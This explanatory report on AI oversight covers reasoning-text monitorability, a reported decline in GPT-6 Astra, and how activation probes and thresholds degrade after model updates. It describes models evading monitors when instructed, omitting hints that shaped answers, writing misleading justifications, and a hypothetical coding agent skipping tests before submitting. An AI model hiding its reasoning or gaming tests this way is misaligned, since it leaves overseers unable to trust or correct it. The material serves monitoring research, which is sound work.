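Some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed stack of layers and then produce one token. What the top layers compute can return to the bottom layers only as written text.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, and a task takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do 100 steps, write down the result, read it back and continue. It therefore needs ten passes and leaves at least nine intermediate results in the text. Real layers don't match steps this neatly, but any model with a fixed number of layers can do only so many dependent steps before it has to write something down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this limit from a model's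 design, as the longest path through the computation that avoids readable text.

This argument shows that the text must contain information the model uses, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

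Models tend to write out reasoning even when they could do it silently. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and consider it a less reliable basis for monitoring. A monitor may still catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, but harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety if the model didn't need to write it.

The coding agent's shortcut falls under propensity, because skipping a few tests takes almost no reasoning. Learning could also leave the monitor with less to read. During the first task, the agent had to work out why the suite hung, and it probably wrote the explanation down. Once the checklist includes quick_test, the agent no longer has to work this out, and its reasoning might only be "run quick_test, then submit". The explanation is now in an old trajectory and a memory file, so the monitor needs those as well as the current text.

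### How much a monitor gains from the text

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues published an early comparison of monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that read only its actions. According to Korbak and colleagues, it indicated that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each one, a second model monitors the first by answering a question about what it did. Some tasks include a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it changed the answer. Others are maths problems with only a few routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the route the model took. In the remaining evaluations, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

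The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. One test of sycophancy (a model changing its behaviour to please the user) was an exception, with very low scores.

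OpenAI also trained a family of models with very different amounts of pretraining (the initial training on text) and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes extra computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

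Auditors can also learn from reasoning text that a test isn't representative. In a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

The same article describes a less encouraging experiment from April 2025, where Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A model can use a hint with hardly any reasoning, so here too the monitor depends on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down.

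### What reinforcement learning does to the text

Korbak and colleagues describe several developments that could make reasoning less informative. One is that developers increasingly train models with rewards for correct outcomes, whereas earlier methods relied almost entirely on data that people had written or judged. If only the outcome counts, nothing rewards a model for keeping its reasoning understandable. They cite older experiments in which models trained this way drifted from readable English.

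Developers may also train the written reasoning directly, for example by rewarding a model for keeping it short. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour from that monitor. Rewarding only the final answer may still affect the reasoning, since the same weights usually produce both. New architectures could also make written reasoning unnecessary by letting a model carry out long chains of reasoning in internal vectors (lists of numbers).

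Silver and Sutton expect self-learning systems to find better ways to think than human language, so they would see some of this as progress. They cite AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But AlphaProof worked with formal proofs. Its success shows that a machine can reason effectively outside ordinary language, but it doesn't show that a language model will abandon English when it learns from rewards.

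Experiments on language models have found less dramatic changes. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitorability rose at first and then changed little in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models for 800 steps on different kinds of tasks. Within the first 300 steps, g-mean² reached a high of 0.06 to 0.17 above its starting value, depending on the training data. Over the remaining steps, the change from that high ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04. Comparing later scores with an earlier high makes some levelling off likely by chance alone, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

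Monitorability depended heavily on the kind of training data. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on science questions significantly lowered its monitorability on coding tests. The model's peak score was 0.64 when training ended with 600 steps of practice at following instructions, and 0.54 without that practice. Better task performance didn't reliably bring better monitorability. A developer can choose training data with this in mind, but an agent that learns from its own work learns from whatever tasks its users give it.

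Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions. This seems to conflict with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, but the two may be compatible. The main tests measured whether the monitor noticed a hint's influence, and a model given a hint can skip the reasoning that a hard question would otherwise require.

### GPT-6 Astra

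This fairly stable pattern did not hold for OpenAI's next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, including its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. For example, in a test with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

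Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that read everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse.

Two further measurements may help explain why the text has become less dependable. The first is controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily shape its reasoning to suit a reader. For the second, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the length of maths problem that Astra can solve in half its attempts without writing any reasoning.

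| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllability, OpenAI (reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Maths without written reasoning, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

AISI warns that the maths result may be too high if similar problems were in Astra's training data. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra's horizon was about four times Sol's in a separate test on chains of simple arithmetic. That is a smaller jump than AISI found, but still a large one.

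Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which undercuts a finding that had looked like good news six months earlier. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Controllability scores across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and reinforcement learning reduced them by more than a factor of ten, as described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose in Astra, but is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved.

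However, controllability is only a proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depends on the instruction and the evaluation.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded, especially on tasks that required little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a hard task requires, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, disputes this inference because an agent can write notes that help it with a task without revealing what it plans to do. For example, a list of how long each test takes is useful to a coding agent whether it plans to run the tests or skip them.

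OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind the model's alignment, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The commentary replies that some of this evidence comes from reading Astra's reasoning, so that evidence has become weaker too. The objection is fair for those results, but it doesn't apply to tests that only record what Astra did. OpenAI says it won't accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit.

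Outside auditors may see less of a model's reasoning than OpenAI does. AISI found that in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries users should receive were missing.

### Why monitorability is falling

According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times before producing a token. If the 100-layer model ran through its layers four times, it could do 400 steps before writing each token, and the 1,000-step calculation would leave as few as two intermediate results in the text instead of nine. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

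Evidence on looping is mixed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a monitor can detect when a model has relied on a user's guess at the correct answer. A model may answer correctly without the guess, so the paper first estimates what share of successes the guess accounts for. If the guess raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, it accounts for at least half the successes. A monitor that attributes 30% of the successes to the guess scores 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

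They varied the number of loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When the prompt told the model to conceal the guess, going from four loops to eight reduced the score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Overall, looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These models are far smaller than Astra, so the results are weak evidence about the size of any effect in Astra.

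OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a later OpenAI study, reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This conclusion may apply especially to an agent that trains on its own trajectories, because its training combines reinforcement learning with model-generated data.

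In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist gives another reason that matters for such agents: models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools (Pachocki, 2026). Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between what they supervise and the reasoning they want to leave alone. Memory notes raise a similar problem. The agent writes them for itself, but they also affect how it treats its next user, so developers have good reason to train against bad ones.

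By December 2026, the decline was a wider concern. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) says AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can restore or improve the information in a model's reasoning, although only in models set up for controlled experiments. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) judges that DiffusionGemma retains most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, even though it generates text in an unusual way. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* predicts that moving to larger designs that reason mainly in vectors would increase unwritten reasoning much more than scaling up ordinary transformers would.

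### Readable text and faithful text

A monitor can understand every sentence of a model's reasoning without learning why the model acted. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately scores legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know could have full coverage but no legibility. Even text that scores well on both may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

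Suppose the coding agent writes, "The tests cover the login code, so it is ready to submit." The sentence is easy to read, but it may not have influenced the decision. To find out, an engineer could change it to say that the network tests are missing and let the agent continue. If the agent still submits in 48 of 50 runs, the decision probably came from the checklist. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the reasoning in this way to see whether the outcome changes.

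A higher monitorability score doesn't necessarily mean more faithful text. Xiong and colleagues found that gains in the score came with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than with answers that relied more on the reasoning. Tests of faithfulness can also be too strict. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

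A plausible explanation can make a monitor miss more violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it also received GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, and in most other comparisons adding the reasoning helped. But the result resembles what METR found with the Hugging Face logs, where agents reading transcripts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying.

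AISI notes that models from the same family may share blind spots. A company could have one monitor judge only the actions and a second, from a different developer, read the reasoning too. The company would then review any case that either monitor flagged. This should catch more violations than either monitor would alone, but also raise more false alarms.

### Plans built on unfamiliar concepts

Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. They want agents to move beyond today's concepts by testing ideas against the world, as people did. A monitor that knows only today's concepts would then be able to read an agent's sentences but not follow its argument, like a Newtonian physicist reading about quantum mechanics.

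Schulz (2025) sets out a plan for safety cases based on reading an agent's reasoning, and lists "alien reasoning" as a threat, along with gradual linguistic drift and hidden messages. No published experiment appears to test how well monitors handle an agent's plan when it uses concepts they have never encountered.

The closest evidence is about unfamiliar wording. AISI could generally understand Astra's compressed reasoning, but it found more phrases whose meaning was unclear than before, and expected context to explain only some of them. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task. METR was similarly confused by the name PHASEONE. In these cases, the ideas behind the wording may have been ordinary.

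A reader with access to the agent's history is more likely to understand its reasoning. Suppose the coding agent's reasoning starts to include the phrase "take the short path". A reader can't judge from today's text alone whether this is safe. But by searching the memory and old trajectories for the first use of the phrase, they can find the hanging test suite and work out that the short path skips the network tests. If the system is learnable in Hughes and colleagues' sense, studying more of its history should also help with genuinely new concepts, though a reader may not learn them as fast as the agent invents them.

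She can also question the agent. OpenAI found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer, without the new reasoning behind it. An agent might give a simplified explanation that leaves out the dangerous part, so she needs to check its answer.

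The reader can check her understanding by writing down what the short path implies for the next ten tasks, including which tests the agent will run, and comparing these predictions with what happens. She may understand a plan well enough to oversee it even if she couldn't have devised it herself. If her predictions keep failing, she should assume she hasn't understood the plan, however fluent the text is, and restrict what the agent can do until she understands more. Monitors that use the network's activations may help in such cases, because they don't depend on what the agent writes.

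## Probes on internal activations, and what happens when the model changes

A probe can check a network's activations for signs of harm even when the written reasoning shows none. But a probe is trained on one version of the network. When further training changes the weights, the activations change too, and the probe still produces scores that may no longer mean the same thing.

### Training a probe and setting its threshold

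Suppose an engineer wants to detect harmful requests. She collects at least a few hundred prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, and runs them through the model. At one layer she records the activations, which in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are 4,096 numbers per token, and averages them over the tokens of the prompt. Each prompt is now a single list of 4,096 numbers. She rescales each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training prompts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups by the score

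s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where z(x) is the rescaled list for prompt x. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a prompt lies. If an update moves a prompt at right angles to w, its score stays the same. The engineer repeats this for several layers and keeps the probe that does best on prompts she held back from training.

To decide which scores should raise an alarm, she runs 1,000 other harmless prompts through the model and sets a threshold T near their tenth-highest score, so that at most 1% of them reach it. AUROC doesn't depend on T because it measures only how reliably harmful prompts score above harmless ones.

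Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic found that using a probe as the first stage of a monitoring system could cut the system's computing cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing its performance. Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, probes trained on short inputs can fail on long ones, which is a concern for agents whose task histories run to many thousands of tokens.

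### What a probe reads beyond the words

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, lists properties that earlier probes detected although the models' outputs did not state them: whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive, and whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. Even if the coding agent's written reasoning has shrunk to "run quick_test, then submit", its activations might still represent that login code contacts a server, and a probe could detect this. However, if the agent follows its checklist without processing this fact, a probe cannot detect it.

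A probe can also detect little more than keywords. In most collections of harmful and harmless prompts, the two groups use different words, so a classifier that only counts words does almost as well as a probe. Tsatsos therefore used XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words occur in both groups, such as a question about killing a Python process and another about killing a person. On these prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes therefore used information beyond word choice, but some of that information reflected how harmful a prompt seemed rather than whether it was harmful.

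### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Each probe was trained to detect one of four things: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or requests that a model should refuse.

The twelve kinds of update fell into two broad groups: quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the network further. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Duan kept the add-on separate in some conditions, merged it into the weights in others, and in one (QLoRA) trained it on top of a quantised model.

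With six layers and five probes per layer, this produced 2,520 combinations, or cells, after Duan left out some quantised versions that weren't available for Gemma. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large, and a probe whose AUROC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
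| Weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

This split makes sense, since quantisation is meant to preserve a network's behaviour and fine-tuning is meant to change it. The add-ons broke almost the same set of probes whether they were kept separate or merged into the model, which indicates that the weight change caused the failures, rather than the way the model was served.

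Large drops were also much more common for some monitors than others, occurring in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. These averages understate the problem for an agent that trains on its experience, because a third of the cells involved quantisation rather than fine-tuning, and quantisation accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Even if all 16 were for personal information, those probes had large drops in 344 of their 420 fine-tuning cells, or 82%.

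Duan suggests that personal information depends on fine details of the text, and that fine-tuning displaces these more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models to handle personal information differently. But fine-tuning on refusals and other safety behaviour left the refusal probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

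These probes read the end of the user's prompt. In a smaller comparison of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. People overseeing an agent usually care more about what it is doing than about what the user asked, so the main results may be too optimistic for them.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. Checking the 30% of cells that this model ranked riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using simpler rankings did. The predictions can help in deciding what to check first, but Duan warns against using them in place of measurements.

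### When the signal has moved

A probe can fail because the network no longer represents the property, or because it now represents the property in a different direction. Training a new probe on the updated model distinguishes the two. Duan did this in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models mostly still represented the property, but in a different direction.

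Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, but the old probe can be repaired without them. In a hypothetical network with only two activations, harmful prompts produce (2, 0) and harmless ones (−2, 0) before an update, and the probe's score is the first number. After the update, harmful prompts produce (0, 2) and harmless ones (0, −2). The probe now scores every prompt 0, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

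An engineer can run a few hundred prompts through both versions of the network, without knowing which prompts are harmful, and compare the activations. She will find that the first number in each old activation equals the second number in the matching new one. A map A that swaps the two numbers turns new activations into old ones, and the frozen probe works again on the mapped activations. In a real network, A is a large matrix fitted to activations with thousands of numbers, and the match is only approximate.

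Duan tested this realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. Maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs made the results much worse, so the method depends on matching the same prompt in both versions of the model. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But the personal-information monitor, which was the most fragile, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

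Other work supports the view that training tends to preserve such signals. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes for truthfulness at successive stages of training the open model OLMo-3. The probes made fewer errors on the later, post-trained versions than on the original.

A probe can still work after the direction it reads has rotated. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models before any chat training) and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's output. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If the line between two groups of prompts rotates by 30°, a probe pointing along the old line still measures cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between them, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

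This seems to contradict the frequent failures that Duan found, but Duan's refusal monitor, which used the same XSTest prompts, was by far the most stable of the four. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from which property each probe detects. An operator can't infer from one robust probe that the others still work after the same update.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem of moving directions by measuring angles. They choose several hundred example prompts as anchors and describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. The same probe can also work on a different model, because that model can process the same anchors. On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of the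 margin by which its AUROC exceeded chance (0.5), so a probe at 0.90 would end up at about 0.84 or better. These probes also degraded less than ordinary ones when the model was updated. Transfer was much worse on some tasks, though. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73.

### How false alarms multiply while the ranking holds

These results all concern AUROC, but an operator runs a probe at a set threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how the same probes performed at those thresholds after 16 updates of public models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 comparisons.

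In the worst case, moving from the base Mistral-7B model to its chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and this was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 comparisons. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write Z for such a score. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Now let an update raise every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, by 1.3:

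- before: P(Z ≥ 2.33) ≈ 1%
- after: P(Z + 1.3 ≥ 2.33) = P(Z ≥ 1.03) ≈ 15%

Adding 1.3 to both a harmful and a harmless score can't change which is higher, so AUROC stays exactly the same.

The same arithmetic comes close to the measured change in detection. If harmful scores are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, an AUROC of 0.917 means their average is 1.96 above the harmless average. Raising all scores by 1.3 should then increase the share of harmful prompts caught from about 36% to 82%. Shire and Kim measured an increase from 40% to 79%. After the update, the Mistral probe caught many more harmful prompts but also raised about fifteen times as many false alarms.

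A model update can also lower a probe's scores. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell by only 0.0043. An operator who tracked only AUROC would have seen almost the same small change in both cases, although one probe had started to produce far too many false alarms and the other had lost about half its detections. The second failure is probably more dangerous, because staff will notice a surge in alarms but may take a drop as good news.

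The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first part of the study and in 3 of 9 in the second. Most of the updates in the first part turned base models into chat models, while most in the second started from models that had already had chat training. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two parts, so they don't attribute the smaller number of large changes in the second part to the kind of update. A small neural network used as a probe failed in much the same way in 7 of the first 9 comparisons, so the problem isn't specific to linear probes.

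### A check that needs only harmless prompts

The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless prompts, so an operator can check it without any harmful ones. Shire and Kim keep the 1,000 or more harmless prompts that set the threshold and run them through the updated model. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁), and compare the expected false-positive rates:

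G = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with normal scores, μ rises from 0 to 1.3 while σ stays at 1, so G is about 15. A 30% rise in the standard deviation alone, with μ still at 0, would have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 3.7%.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 92% of those in which the false-positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the combinations with such a change. Counting the stored prompts that reach the threshold before and after the update worked about as well as calculating G.

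Resetting T using the new scores of the same harmless prompts fixes this. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. After the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts with the old threshold but 35% with the new one, compared with 40% before the update. Most of the apparent gain in detection had come from flagging more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones.

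Realignment didn't reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the map on three groups of nine updates each. Ridge regression, which can stretch and shrink the activations as well as rotate them, left the rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine cases in every group. A map restricted to rotations and reflections missed by that much in 6, 4 and 3 of the nine. AUROC remained acceptable throughout, as it had been without realignment. Duan judged the 111 successful repairs in his test by AUROC, so these results don't contradict them. An operator who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate, and probably set a new threshold.

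### From one training stage to the next

After the initial training on text, developers typically train a language model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on comparisons between answers (preference training), and then often with reinforcement learning. Two anonymous papers, both still under review, follow probes through these stages. The findings reported here come from Shire and Kim's descriptions of those papers.

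*Fighting the Drift* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes refitted at each of the three training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between them opened after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment without labels closed much of this gap, but realigned probes sometimes performed worse than refitted ones, and could even perform worse than the frozen probes. This result is less favourable to realignment than Duan's 111 out of 111.

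*The Base Case* (2026) tested probes on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with the threshold set for 5% false positives. The probes still ranked prompts well at later training stages, but the false-positive rate drifted. It moved less when the updated model had already been through these stages than when it was a base model. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs worked only when they came from the same population as the inputs originally used to set it. For the coding agent, a threshold reset on everyday chat questions might therefore be wrong for software tasks.

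Shire and Kim's measurements fit this pattern. False positives rose almost sixfold when OLMo-2 went from base model to supervised fine-tuning, though the prompt format changed at the same time. In four later steps of OLMo-2 and a similar model, the false positive rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. This is somewhat reassuring for agents that keep learning after release, because they start from a model late in this sequence.

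The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because a preliminary run showed that their activations hardly differed from the base model's. But the blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports an experiment by the safety group FAR.AI in which ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks reduced a deception probe's AUROC on other kinds of task from 0.991 to 0.376. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score deceptive cases lower than honest ones. If the figure is right, a small average change in activations doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will still work.

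Some operators also use a probe's direction to suppress the behaviour it detects. Besides a good AUROC, this requires that the direction still influence what the model does. *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, according to which the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

### An agent that changes every day

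These studies compare a few versions of open models, with up to 9 billion parameters in Shire and Kim's study and 32 billion in Tsatsos's. None follows a probe through hundreds of successive updates, but Cursor's Composer can get new weights every five hours.

Small shifts could accumulate at that pace. Suppose each release raises the scores of harmless inputs by 0.02 standard deviations. The false-positive rate goes from 1% to about 1.05%, and a check against the previous release finds nothing wrong. After 65 releases, or about two weeks, the scores have risen by 1.3 standard deviations and the rate is about 15%. If the shifts went up and down at random, the typical total would be about 0.16, and the rate would stay below 2%. Nobody has published measurements of which pattern is closer to what happens in practice. An operator can guard against steady drift by comparing each release's scores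 with those from when the threshold was set, rather than with the previous release's.

A short round of training can also do considerable damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps. On all three, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps, although they had predicted that the error would grow with more steps. Training on the two safety datasets caused at least five times as much error as training on general instructions. They ran each combination only once, so the pattern may not hold in general.

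The invented coding agent learns through memory and its weights never change, so its probes can't go stale in the way Duan measured. But activations depend on everything in the context, including retrieved notes, so a threshold set before the agent had any notes may be wrong once every task begins with a page of them. None of these studies tested this. A careful operator would rerun the stored harmless tasks with the agent's current memory loaded to check the threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.

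### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

Checking and resetting keep an old probe working on the property it was trained to detect, but can't extend it to a new property. A probe for harmful requests can't be expected to react when the coding agent skips the network tests, since the user's request for login code is harmless. The engineer could train a probe for this habit, but she would need examples of the agent skipping relevant tests, and she would have to know about the habit already to collect them.

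Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a behaviour that someone had to notice before a probe could be trained to detect it. During preference training, the open model OLMo 2 became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. A team that tested only plain harmful requests before and after this stage would have missed the change and had no reason to collect harmful requests with distractors for a probe's training set.

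The same property can look different in a new setting, even when the model has not changed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) took probes trained to detect unsafe combinations of images and requests and applied them to benchmarks they had not been trained on. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, whereas probes trained on the new benchmark reached 0.80 to 0.98. The transferred probes did not reliably rank unsafe cases above safe ones, so a new threshold couldn't fix them. With a target of 5% false positives, they caught at most 15% of unsafe cases, even when the researchers used the test labels to choose the threshold. An agent that learns from experience may change its weights and meet new kinds of task in the same week, and testing the probe on stored harmless prompts from old tasks would reveal only a shift in the threshold.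 To find out whether the probe still recognises harm in the new tasks, someone has to collect and label examples of that harm, unless a method that finds features without labels has already picked it up.

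## Finding concepts the network has newly learned

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples, so it could in principle show engineers that a network has started using a concept they hadn't thought to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model uses far more concepts than there are numbers in one layer's activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Naseem (2026) describes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, the network stores concepts as overlapping directions, so each number helps represent many concepts and means little on its own.

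A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, with one entry per feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

x̂ = Wz + b

Column j of W is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with activity in z at a rate λ that the researchers choose.

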